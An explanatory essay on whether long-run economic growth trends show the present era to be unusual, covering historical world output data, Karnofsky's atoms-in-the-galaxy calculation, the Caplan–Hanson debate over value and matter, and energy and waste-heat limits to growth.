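# Economic growth trends as evidence that the present era is unusual

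## How fast the economy has grown, and what is claimed about it

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For about two centuries, world output has risen by a few percent in a typical year. This is extremely fast compared with growth during the thousands of years of farming that came before, though it seems normal because nobody alive has known anything else. Several economists and philosophers argue from this contrast that growth at this rate must end, that it may soon speed up or break down, and that people now living may therefore have unusual influence over everything that follows.

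### What the growth figures measure

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for a single country. The newest official projection comes from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. On 4 December 2026 it forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a similar forecast in October of 3.1% for 2026, after growth of 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

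Small growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy's doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate. At 2% a year an economy doubles in about 35 years, at 3.2% in about 22, and at 0.05% in about 1,400.

Total output can rise because there are more people or because each person produces more, and the two growth rates roughly add up. If population grows by 1% and output per person by 2%, total output grows by about 3%. Output per person, or GDP per capita, is a country's GDP divided by its population, and economists use it as a rough measure of average income. Our World in Data puts it below $1,000 a year in the poorest countries and more than 50 times higher in rich ones.

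That gap explains why some countries grow much faster than others. Growth in the richest economies, called frontier growth, must come from new ideas because they have no one ahead of them to copy. Poorer economies can grow by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. This catch-up growth is usually faster. According to the IMF, advanced economies grew by 2.0% in 2025, while emerging and developing economies grew by 4.5%, with China at 5% and India at 7.7%.

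World growth of 3% combines frontier growth with catch-up growth, which can last only as long as there is a gap to close. For that reason, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, deliberately uses a lower frontier rate of 2% to reason about the far future in *This Can't Go On*. The essay is one of the best-known arguments that the present is unusual. The 2% is a guess, but Karnofsky checked it against American data. Total output in the United States grew by 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020, and by 2.05% a year over the last five of those years.

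### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument turns on which kind of curve the world economy has been following. Three kinds matter.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. In symbols, dN/dt = N/T, where N is the current size and T is a fixed number of years, so the amount added each year is a fixed fraction of N. The curve eventually passes every bound, but it has a finite value at every date, as *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out.

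Hyperbolic growth, also called superexponential, is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so that dN/dt = N²/C for some constant C. The solution is N = C/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) gives a worked case, a curve of this form fitted to estimates of world GDP from the year 1 to 1973. With output in billions of 1990 dollars, C comes to about 227,906 and t₀ to 1987. The curve then runs as follows:

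| Year | Output on the curve | Growth rate | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1787 | $1.14 trillion | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1887 | $2.28 trillion | 1% | 50 |
| 1937 | $4.56 trillion | 2% | 25 |
| 1962 | $9.12 trillion | 4% | 12.5 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit in before 1987. Such a date is called a singularity, the point at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity and can no longer describe anything real. The economist Robert Solow joked that predicting a quantity will eventually pass any bound is quite different from predicting it will do so "before Christmas". World output was still finite after 1987, so the economy had left this curve by then.

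A levelling-off curve is almost exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling. The standard one is the logistic curve, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the size, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate when N is far below K. If K is 100 and r is 3% a year, growth is 2.97% a year at size 1, 1.5% at size 50 and 0.3% at size 90. World population since 1950 fits a curve like this well. The one fitted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 9.0 billion people in 2040, close to the United States Census Bureau's forecast of 9.17 billion.

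On its own, the early part of the logistic curve, where growth slips from 2.97% to perhaps 2.9%, is very hard to distinguish from an exponential, and so are the early centuries of a hyperbola. This is a persistent problem with the economic record, because good figures cover only a short period.

### The record in outline

Economic historians commonly divide the human past into three growth modes (foraging, farming and industry), each a long period with its own roughly constant growth rate. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) takes this division from the economist Robin Hanson and dates the start of farming to about 11,000 years ago and the start of industry to about 250 years ago. By these dates, the industrial era covers the last 0.08% of the roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed, and Naudé calls its growth "an anomalous event".

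The numbers most often used in this debate come from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy. Roodman assembled a series for gross world product (GWP) that begins in 10,000 BCE, with the older part reconstructed from thin evidence. The first value, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is just 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year each. GWP reached $741 billion by 1820 and $73.6 trillion by 2019.

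On those three figures, output grew about 460-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1820, which is just under nine doublings in nearly twelve thousand years, or an average of 0.05% a year. Between 1820 and 2019 it grew about 100-fold, which is between six and seven doublings in two centuries, or an average of 2.3% a year. The latest doubling in the series took nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019.

The averages don't show that the source of growth changed around 1800. Until then, as Roodman notes, most people lived barely above subsistence. Better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep fed more people but did little to make each of them richer, so output grew mostly through population. After 1800, income per person also began a sustained rise. In *GDP per capita since 1820*, Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014) found that the world average rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, which works out at 1.2% a year, and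 that the gains were very uneven between countries.

The United States, at or near the frontier for much of that time, shows how steady modern growth can be. Its output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. The rate after 1900 is similar. Macmillan's *U.S. Real GDP per Capita*, a table built on the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, gives output per person in 2010 as 7.58 times its 1900 level, or about 1.9% growth a year, despite a depression and two world wars.

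### Two charts of the same data

Karnofsky makes the case with two charts. One shows world output since 1950 on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples ($1 trillion to $10 trillion takes as much room as $10 trillion to $100 trillion). Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such an axis, and the line for world output is very nearly straight. The natural way to extend it is to keep it straight, which means assuming that growth continues at about the same rate. Karnofsky calls this outlook "Business As Usual".

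The other chart begins in 5000 BC, and its line steepens until it is almost vertical at the right-hand edge. The line has no obvious straight continuation, and Karnofsky draws several dotted lines from its end to quite different futures. Yet both charts use the same data. If the longer chart were 20 centimetres wide, everything since 1950 would fit into the last two millimetres.

On an ordinary axis, even steady exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, so the shape of the long chart is not enough to show that growth accelerated. On a logarithmic axis, steady growth is a straight line. Roodman plotted the series from 10,000 BCE on a logarithmic axis and found that the data followed the best-fitting straight line poorly, so the speed-up is in the data and is not an effect of the axis. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses a different reconstruction,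 also concludes that a constant rate is a poor model of the past, because growth rates in the record range over five orders of magnitude.

But the short chart does tell us something about the longer trend. Any smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, so a straight line over a few decades would normally be weak evidence about the longer trend, but a hyperbola close to its singularity bends sharply even over that span. On the curve in the table above, the growth rate rises from 2% to 4% in the 25 years after 1937 and would reach 8% about twelve years later, a bend that would be obvious on a chart beginning in 1950. The real economy shows no such bend. AI Impacts finds that growth has fallen well behind the long-run trend, with the acceleration reversing over the past half-century, and leaves open whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or the recent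 slowdown. I think neither chart settles the matter, though the long one is good evidence that growth rates can change enormously and the short one is good evidence that they have not been rising lately.

### The chain of claims

The step from these figures to the idea that the present is special involves four separate claims:

- Growth now is unusual compared with the past.
- Growth now is unusual compared with any long future.
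- A change of regime is near.
- The present is therefore a pivotal time, a period in which people can affect the long-run future far more than people at most other times can.

Writers often treat these claims as one, though each can be true while the next is false. Present growth could be very fast by historical standards and still be the start of a permanent condition. People in the twenty-first century would then resemble the first few generations of farmers, who were unusual only compared with their ancestors. Ruling this out requires an argument about limits, such as Karnofsky's calculation that after less than ten thousand years of 2% annual growth, the galaxy would have to support more than one economy the size of today's world economy per atom.

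Even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't establish when growth will change. A limit thousands of years away is compatible with many more centuries of ordinary growth, or with a decline too gradual for any generation to notice. Those who think a change is near usually have one of three outcomes in mind. Stagnation is a lasting fall in the growth rate to zero or near zero without a catastrophe. Explosive growth is growth in world output of 30% a year or more, which would double the economy in under three years. Collapse is a catastrophe that sharply reduces output or population, or ends humanity. Karnofsky thinks an explosion would be "right on trend" and concedes that the charts don't suggest a collapse, which has to be argued for on other grounds. Naudé does expect a collapse, for ecological reasons.

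Conventional forecasts are much more modest. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), Roodman describes a reasonable forecast for this century as growth settling at 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and more countries reach the frontier. That would be a slowdown, but hardly a break with the past two centuries. Roodman contrasts this with a statistical model of the whole record since 10,000 BCE, in which an explosion is almost inevitable. The two forecasts differ so sharply because they are based on different periods of history.

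Even if a change in growth regime were close, the present would not necessarily be pivotal. The change might result from the actions of so many people that no one could steer it, or its effects might fade over later centuries. The early industrial revolution was as large a change in growth regime as any on record, yet it is far from clear that an ordinary person in 1780 could have done much to alter where it led. The present could also be pivotal without such a change. If a nuclear war could permanently wreck civilisation, people now have great influence over the future whatever the growth rate.

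Hanson and Karnofsky have argued for this chain of reasoning. The philosopher William MacAskill agrees with them that present growth is unusual but doubts that this is enough to make the present the most influential time. The researcher Ben Garfinkel questions whether the historical data really show a smooth acceleration, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks explosive growth is unlikely.

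## Why growth of a few percent a year cannot last ten thousand years

The claim that present growth is unusual compared with any long future rests mainly on a calculation about compound growth. Karnofsky calculates how large the economy would be in 8,200 years if it grew by 2% a year. Output would grow by a factor of 1.02 each year, and so by 1.02 to the power 8,200 over the whole period, which is about 3×10⁷⁰ (a 3 followed by seventy zeros).

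Karnofsky then estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 trillion times that of the sun, which is about 2×10³⁰ kilograms. Hydrogen atoms, the lightest kind, have a mass of about 1.67×10⁻²⁷ kilograms each. Dividing the galaxy's mass by this figure gives 5.4×10⁶⁹ atoms, or fewer than 10⁷⁰. Each atom would therefore have to support at least three economies the size of today's world economy. People couldn't fetch more atoms from elsewhere, because even light travels only 8,200 light-years in that time and the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

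This count is far too high. It includes dark matter, which isn't made of atoms, and most of the galaxy would be out of reach anyway. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) put the mass of the galaxy and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion suns, only 6.5% of it ordinary matter, which works out at roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. But errors of this size hardly matter, because at 2% a year, output grows tenfold every 116 years. If only a hundredth as many atoms were available, the date would be about 230 years earlier, and a million extra galaxies would make it about 700 years later.

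How long output would take to reach 3×10⁷⁰ times its present level depends strongly on the growth rate. That increase requires about 234 doublings, so it would take about 234 times the doubling time. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, derive a similar rule for energy use, in which the time left before a limit is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate.

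| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years until output is 3×10⁷⁰ times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 162,000 |
| 1% | 70 years | 16,300 |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,200 |
| 3% | 23 years | 5,500 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 3,500 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 620 |

Karnofsky adapted the argument from Hanson's *Limits to Growth* (2009), which used a faster growth rate, with the world economy doubling every fifteen years, as in the fifth row of the table. Ten thousand years contain 667 such doublings, which multiply output by about 10²⁰⁰. Hanson began with ten billion people and allowed them 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. With the same fifteen-year doubling, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), the economy would need to support one person per atom after three thousand years. Slower growth just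 delays the problem. Hanson calculated that an economy doubling once a century would still grow by a factor of 10³⁰¹⁰ in a million years.

A third version gives a figure that doesn't fit the others. MacAskill (2020) writes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that 10,000 years of 2% growth would produce 10¹⁹ times present-day world output for every atom in the galaxy. Output would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶ over that period, the number that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* also gives. Dividing that by 10⁷⁰ atoms gives 10¹⁶. MacAskill's 10¹⁹ would require a galaxy of 10⁶⁷ atoms, fewer than even the estimate for ordinary matter alone. The argument works equally well with either number despite the thousandfold difference, because an economy growing by 2% a year grows a thousandfold in 350 years.

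### Whether value needs matter

The main objection starts from the fact that no law of physics sets a maximum output per atom. Output is the sum of what people pay for things, and what they pay has no fixed relation to the amount of material involved. The economist Bryan Caplan told Hanson at Econlib (2009) that economics "is about value, not matter". Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century, after which everyone could preside over a simulated utopia and growth of 1% or even 10% a year could continue for ever inside the simulations. He did not expect a shortage of computing power to prevent this, since few people would care whether a simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level.

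Hanson replied that no virtual world could be good enough. Someone living at 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence could buy a subsistence life with 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of their income. Hanson illustrated how extreme this is with a gamble. Suppose a person at subsistence gets satisfaction proportional to the square root of income, so that four times the income gives twice the satisfaction. This person can either take a certain twentyfold rise in income, up to today's world average, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive the 10¹⁴⁰-fold rise only if every die shows a 1. The certain rise multiplies satisfaction by about 4.5. Rolling has a 10⁻⁶⁹ chance of multiplying it by 10⁷⁰, for an average multiple of about 10, so the person should roll. Hanson could not believe that any experience would justify such a bet.

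However, this result depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Economists often assume that it rises with the logarithm, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. Then the 10¹⁴⁰-fold rise is worth only about 108 times as much as the twentyfold one, and the person should refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning is nearly 1%. An improvement a hundred times as great as the move from subsistence to today's average income is still hard to imagine, but it is much less absurd than one that would justify gambling on 69 dice all landing on 1.

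Caplan tried again in a second post at Econlib (2009), imagining a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine so good that whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why that shouldn't count as a standard of living infinitely greater than ours. Hanson asked in return whether the person would give up half of an ordinary income for an arbitrarily small chance of having this power, or for having it for an arbitrarily short time. If some chance is too small to be worth half an income, then the value of the power is finite.

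Caplan's example is also a poor model of growth, because a person who already has every wish granted cannot become better off, and growth requires each year to be better than the last by the same proportion. The universe also might not stay so empty. The economist Tyler Cowen commented under the first post that Hanson would probably expect virtual people to be the easiest thing to produce. Hanson thinks that within a million years economic growth must fall below the rate at which the population could grow, which would allow a growing population to push incomes back down.

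The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different doubt in a comment on Hanson's post. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. If they are right, and each state has a finite value, then the region has a maximum value, that of its best state. But we can know that a maximum exists without knowing how large it is or how fast it rises as the region grows. Ord added that some arrangements of matter might have infinite value.

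The number of possible states doesn't rule out 2% growth. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the space within reach over the next 100,000 years could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits. At that rate of growth, output would increase by a factor of 10⁸⁶ in ten thousand years, and writing that number down takes fewer than 300 bits, about as many as 36 characters of ordinary text. The difficulty is finding something worth that much, and they doubt that any sensible idea of value consists only of storing enormous numbers.

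They also imagined making the economy as productive as possible by turning the entire mass of the galaxy into people, 4×10⁴⁰ of them, ignoring their need for food, air and gravity. If each person produced a million dollars' worth of value every year for 100,000 years, the total would represent an annual return of only 0.08% on the present value of everything humanity produces. If each produced a googol dollars' worth (10¹⁰⁰) every year, the return would be 0.3%. The second assumption is a useful test of Karnofsky's argument because it gives each person about 10⁸⁶ times the output of the whole world today. That economy would be roughly 4×10¹²⁶ times as large as ours, and growth of 2% a year would still reach that size in under 15,000 years.

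Karnofsky (2021) answers the objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by trying to put a ceiling on how good a life could be. Karnofsky supposes that the best single second of your life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, then imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is that good, and a galaxy in which every atom is a person having a perfect year. Karnofsky puts the total at 3×10⁷⁸ times today's world output, which 2% growth would reach in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky uses 3×10⁸ seconds in a year, but the correct figure is about 3×10⁷, which brings the date forward by a little over a century.) After another 1,200 years of the same growth, each of these people would need a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

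I don't think the perfect year fully answers Ord, because its ceiling assumes minds like ours. A far larger mind might have experiences it valued more than any human could value anything. Karnofsky accepts that 2% growth for ten thousand years is possible in theory but argues that it is implausible. A civilisation that had worked out which arrangements of matter were most valuable would probably build them and approach the limit quickly, rather than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. This seems to me the better argument. Caplan may be right that atoms set no limit on value, but steady growth also needs something to keep producing improvements at the same proportional rate, and a trend about two centuries old is a weak reason to expect that for another hundred centuries.

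### What "2% growth" would mean

All these calculations treat output as a single quantity that we can compare across ten thousand years. Statisticians measure growth by comparing the quantities of goods in neighbouring years, weighted by those years' prices, and multiplying the yearly changes together. This works well over short periods, when most goods stay the same, but over long periods the goods change too much to compare. MacAskill notes that someone with an overwhelming preference for dodo meat would consider some people in the past far richer than anyone alive today.

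Linked yearly figures can also keep rising when it is unclear how much better off anyone is. Suppose people spend half their income on food and housing, which are in fixed supply, and half on virtual entertainment, which statisticians judge to improve by 4% a year. Measured output then grows by 2% a year. If the improvements continued and the spending split stayed the same, measured output after 8,200 years would be 3×10⁷⁰ times its present level, though food and housing would not have changed. If the share of income spent on entertainment fell to a tenth as it got cheaper, measured growth would fall to 0.4% a year.

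Physics doesn't obviously forbid the first of these outcomes. Karnofsky excludes it by stipulating that whatever is really valuable about today's output must grow by 2% every year. This is a fair reply to people who say wealth can keep rising without more material, since they presumably have real benefits in mind. But it narrows the conclusion, which no longer covers every growth figure a statistical office might publish.

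The conclusion is strongest for things that need matter or energy, such as people, machines and computing. Virtual goods need computers too. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power every two years for more than 600 years. If the value of a simulation depends on how much computing it uses, Caplan's virtual economy eventually reaches a physical limit, as a material economy does.

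### How growth could end

Karnofsky describes stagnation, explosion and collapse as alternatives to continued growth at this rate, and adds that "maybe something else will happen". An explosion would also have to end in slower growth or decline, because an economy that doubled every year would pass the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20.

Karnofsky uses "stagnation" even for growth that slows gradually, so the word covers a very wide range of futures. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which growth falls roughly as it rose. World growth peaks at 5.9% around 1965, then drops to 1.8% by 2037, 1% by 2082 and 0.13% by 2992. The OECD's forecast of 3.3% for 2028 suggests that any such decline is coming later than the model projects. The essay treats the model as one possibility among several and doesn't rule out a return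 to growth faster than in the 1960s.

A fade could be slower still. If growth started at 2% and the rate halved every thousand years, output would level off at roughly three trillion times its present size, far short of one world economy per atom. Even if the rate took 5,600 years to halve, output would never reach 10⁷⁰ times today's. Growth a century from now would then be 1.975% a year, which statisticians could not distinguish from 2%. The economy would eventually stagnate, but for many centuries it would look like what Karnofsky calls Business As Usual.

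Repeated rises and falls are harder to classify. After each disaster that destroyed nine-tenths of output, the economy could grow at 2% a year for 116 years before returning to its previous size. A civilisation that kept suffering such disasters could therefore grow fast in most years and never approach the limit. Karnofsky allows for this with a zig-zag line on the long chart. This pattern doesn't fit Karnofsky's description of collapse, in which civilisation never regains today's rate of growth, though every fall would be a collapse in the ordinary sense.

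Growth could also continue forever at a steadily falling percentage rate. Sandberg and Manheim point out that a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would fill a sphere, so the matter it can reach would grow with the cube of time. Rolf Andreassen, a reader of Caplan's first post, made the same point in 2009. If output is proportional to the sphere's volume, its annual growth rate after t years of expansion is 3/t. That gives 2% in year 150, 0.3% in year 1,000 and, in year 6,000, 0.05%, which was the average rate between 10,000 BCE and 1820.

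The same geometry shows when exponential growth would have to end. To keep growing at 2% by expansion alone, a civilisation must extend its radius by two-thirds of a percent a year. Once the radius passes 150 light-years, that means moving faster than light. Nachtrieb and Smith derive this condition for a civilisation that lives on starlight. Expanding through real space would be harder than the formula implies, because matter is unevenly spread and a gap of about a million light-years separates the Milky Way's small satellite galaxies from the next large galaxy. Better use of each atom could raise growth above 3/t for a while, but if value per atom has any ceiling, output can grow no faster than the cube of time in the long run.

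The list of three is exhaustive only if stagnation includes both a slowdown too gradual to notice and endless growth at a falling percentage rate, and if collapse includes disasters from which people recover. With definitions this broad, the list does little more than restate that 2% growth can't last. It doesn't imply that the three outcomes would be dramatic events, or that one of them must be coming soon.

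### One of the eighty fastest centuries

Karnofsky also concludes from the arithmetic that this is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If 2% growth can last for at most another 8,200 years, at most 82 future centuries can match the present one. Any century that grew faster would use up more of the 234 doublings and leave fewer for the rest. The zig-zag is an exception, because disasters would shrink the economy and make room for more fast centuries.

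The exact number of centuries is uncertain. It would be about 51 at 3.2% a year, the OECD's forecast for world growth in 2026. After allowing for the perfect year, Karnofsky makes the looser claim that each of the last hundred-odd years will turn out to be among the 10,000 fastest-growing. How remarkable this is depends on how long people survive. If they last another million years, or 10,000 centuries, a place in the top 80 puts this century in the top 1%. If they die out in a few thousand years, growth could be as fast in most of the remaining centuries, and this one would be unusual mainly compared with the past.

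The ranking also doesn't distinguish this century from nearby ones. The economy could grow at 2% a year for the next eighty centuries, and people in the year 9000 could then make the same claim about their own century. MacAskill similarly argues that fast growth sets apart a period of several thousand years but gives little reason to single out the present century within it.

### How little of the limit this century could use

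Growth of 2% a year until 2100 would multiply output by a little over four, which uses about two of the 234 doublings. Even explosive growth of 30% a year, starting today, would use only 28 by then. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against such growth, similarly concludes that fundamental physical limits in general must stop growth eventually, but that the economy is too far from them to rule out an explosion this century.

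The atoms calculation is therefore equally compatible with explosive growth in the 2040s, a collapse in the 2080s and another five thousand years of 2% growth. Continued growth would reach limits on energy use and waste heat much sooner than the limit set by atoms, at least if the economy stays on Earth.

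## Energy use, waste heat and the pace of invention

The argument about limits is more concrete for energy use than for output, because a joule is the same amount of energy in every century. If energy use keeps growing at recent rates, it will reach its limits in hundreds of years.

### Outgrowing the sun

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy calculated what would happen if energy use grew by 2.3% a year from its present level of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). That rate is close to the average for the past century, and it conveniently gives a tenfold rise every hundred years. Energy use would pass all the sunlight reaching Earth, about 173,000 terawatts, in just over 400 years and the sun's entire output in about 1,300. It would pass the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that, which is impossible because most of them are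 too far away to reach in time.

Murphy offers this as an illustration and not a forecast, and growth has already slowed. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), world energy demand rose sixfold over the past 75 years, or 2.4% a year. Supply grew by only 1.7% in 2025, passing 600 exajoules (about 19 terawatts). At 1.7% a year, energy use would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 540 years.

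Sunlight is not a strict limit, however, because nuclear reactors could in principle produce more energy than the sun delivers. The difficulty then is getting rid of the heat.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's fuel warms the engine, the brakes and the air, and a computer's electricity warms the room. Earth loses heat by radiating it to space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's temperature, T, therefore settles where σT⁴ = S + Q, where S is the sunlight Earth absorbs (about 240 watts per square metre), Q is the heat people add and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Murphy adds 33°C to the result to account for the greenhouse effect.

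If energy use grows tenfold each century from its level in 2000, this formula gives less than 0.1°C of warming by 2100, about 0.7°C by 2200, 7°C by 2300 and more than 50°C by 2400. The surface reaches the boiling point of water a few decades later, when people are producing about twice as much heat as Earth absorbs from the sun.

The effect is tiny for now. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. They also consider dangers that would come well before boiling. Modelling by other researchers suggests that rapid warming of about 6°C might collapse global biodiversity. Earth could begin to lose its liquid water at about 42°C of warming.

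Their main result is that a planet whose energy use grows by about 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. They count from the start of industrial growth, about 1800 in Earth's case, so more than two of those ten centuries have already passed. Starting from present energy use instead, their formula gives these dates:

| Annual growth in energy use | Years until 6°C of warming | Years until 42°C of warming |
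|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 840 |
| 1.7% | 370 | 500 |
| 2.3% | 270 | 370 |

The figures cover waste heat alone, and Balbi and Lingam expect the real warming to be worse because their model leaves out changes in the atmosphere. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, their formula gave 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Better engineering would not help much, because even if every machine produced only a tenth as much heat, growth of 2.3% a year would cancel the gain in a century.

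How much energy use warms the Earth depends partly on the source. Coal, fission and fusion release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel mostly collects sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so a perfectly black panel adds about 0.3 joules of heat for every joule it collects. If energy use grows 2.3% a year, this difference delays the warming by about 50 years. But solar power on Earth can never exceed the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that arrive, and covering the whole planet with perfect panels would warm it by about 27°C, by the same formula. Wind, water and tidal power may add no heat directly, though Balbi and Lingam doubt that these sources could supply endless exponential growth.

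People could also reduce incoming sunlight, with reflective particles in the atmosphere or shades in space. But blocking all of it would offset only 240 watts per square metre of human heat, which 2.3% growth reaches in about 380 years. Moving industry into space would remove the waste-heat limit on Earth, but the sun's total output would then be the limit. Balbi and Lingam note that chemical rockets would take about 100,000 years to reach neighbouring stars, which is far too slow to keep up with exponential growth.

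If output had to grow in step with energy use, growth could continue at this century's rate for only a few more centuries, rather than the 82 that the atoms calculation allows. That would make the present much more unusual, although four or five centuries is still a long time compared with most forecasts of an imminent change.

### Whether output can outgrow energy use

Output has grown faster than energy use. The Energy Institute reports that the world economy grew 14-fold over the 75 years in which energy demand rose sixfold, so a unit of output now takes about 43% as much energy as it did at the start of that period. In Murphy's similar calculation for annual growth, energy use rises by about 2% a year and the energy needed per unit of output falls by about 1%, so output grows by about 3%.

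Energy use and GDP have separated more clearly in rich countries. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* shows that the two rose together in the United States until 1973, after which energy use stayed more or less flat while GDP kept growing. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, energy use grew significantly until 2000 and was flat after that (*The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption*, 2026). Either way, the country used slightly less energy in 2025 than at its peak in 2007. The research group EPRINC calculates that the US economy was 9.5 times as large in 2025 as in 1949 and used 30% as much energy per dollar of GDP (*U.S. Energy Intensity 1949-2025*, 2026).

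Energy use per person has fallen too. The efficiency group ACEEE (2020) found that it dropped by 13% in the United States between 2000 and 2009, then held steady until 2019. In Britain, the energy delivered to final users has trended downward since about 2000, according to the UK government's *Energy Consumption in the UK 2025* (2025), though it rose by 2.6% in 2024.

Some of this saving is an accounting effect. A country that closes its steelworks and imports steel uses less energy at home, but making the steel still uses energy abroad. Murphy cites a study of Switzerland that attributed much of the apparent saving to outsourcing. World figures avoid this problem. They show that energy use per unit of output has fallen but total energy use has not. The International Energy Agency reports that the fall in energy use per unit of output has slowed, from about 2% a year in the 2010s to 1.3%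 a year since 2019. American energy use rose by 2% in 2025, partly because of data centres.

Murphy accepts that energy per unit of output has fallen but argues that it can't keep falling forever. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient. LED lamps give about ten times as much light per watt as filament bulbs and reach at least a third of the theoretical maximum for white light. The energy think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat. Eliminating all this waste would triple the useful energy, enough for only about 55 years of 2% annual growth.

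After that, growth would have to come from things that need little or no extra energy, such as counselling or trading in art. Murphy imagines that energy and materials stop growing when half the economy depends on them. If total output still grows tenfold a century, the physical share falls to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and fuel would then cost people almost nothing relative to their incomes, and Murphy thinks a rich buyer could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share must eventually stop shrinking, and that total growth must stop with it. If the physical share could fall no lower than 25%, for example, output would only double before levelling off.

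This conclusion doesn't follow, because Murphy calculates the shares as if relative prices stayed fixed. As people get richer, a necessity in fixed supply becomes more expensive relative to other goods. It can therefore keep a constant share of spending while everything else continues to improve, as food and housing did in the earlier example of virtual entertainment. Expensive necessities would slow growth but not necessarily end it. Growth would gradually stop if necessities took an ever larger share of spending, or if people ran out of ways to improve the rest, which is what Caplan and Hanson disagreed about.

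Historical data provide only limited evidence on whether energy's share of the economy could become very small. The think tank AEI calculates that American spending on gasoline fell from 5.1% of GDP in 1980 to about 1.5% in 2024. In Britain, energy companies' share of the economy fell from 10.4% in 1982 to 2.7% in 2025, according to *UK Energy in Brief 2026*, from the government's energy department (DESNZ). But both comparisons start from peaks, and neither country faced a fixed world supply of energy.

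An energy limit need not end growth within a few decades, because output can grow without a rise in energy use. If energy use stopped rising today and energy per unit of output kept falling by 1.3% a year, the economy would still be about 2.6 times as large in 2100. This argument is much weaker over longer periods. After a thousand years at the same pace, each joule would have to support about 400,000 times as much output as it does now, and more efficient motors and lamps could provide only a tiny part of that improvement.

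### Fossil fuels as a brief pulse

The geophysicist M. King Hubbert used a longer view to argue that the industrial era is exceptional. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) charts fossil fuel use from 5,000 years in the past to 5,000 years in the future as a single narrow spike. Coal, oil and gas took hundreds of millions of years to form, so people can use them up only once, and production must rise from zero, pass one or more peaks and return to zero. In testimony to Congress, Hubbert (1974) estimated that people would use the middle 80% of all fossil fuels within about three centuries, or 3% of the time the chart covers.

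Part of Hubbert's evidence is less striking than it sounds, because any quantity that grows exponentially gives similar results at every date. *Our Resources* (Daniels, Hubbert and Wigner, 1949) reported that more than three-quarters of all the fossil energy people had ever used had been burned since 1900. In 1974 Hubbert added that half of all the oil produced by 1970 had been produced since 1960. If annual production doubles every ten years, the latest ten years always account for about half of the total so far. Fossil fuel use forms a spike only if it later declines, as it must because the fuel is finite.

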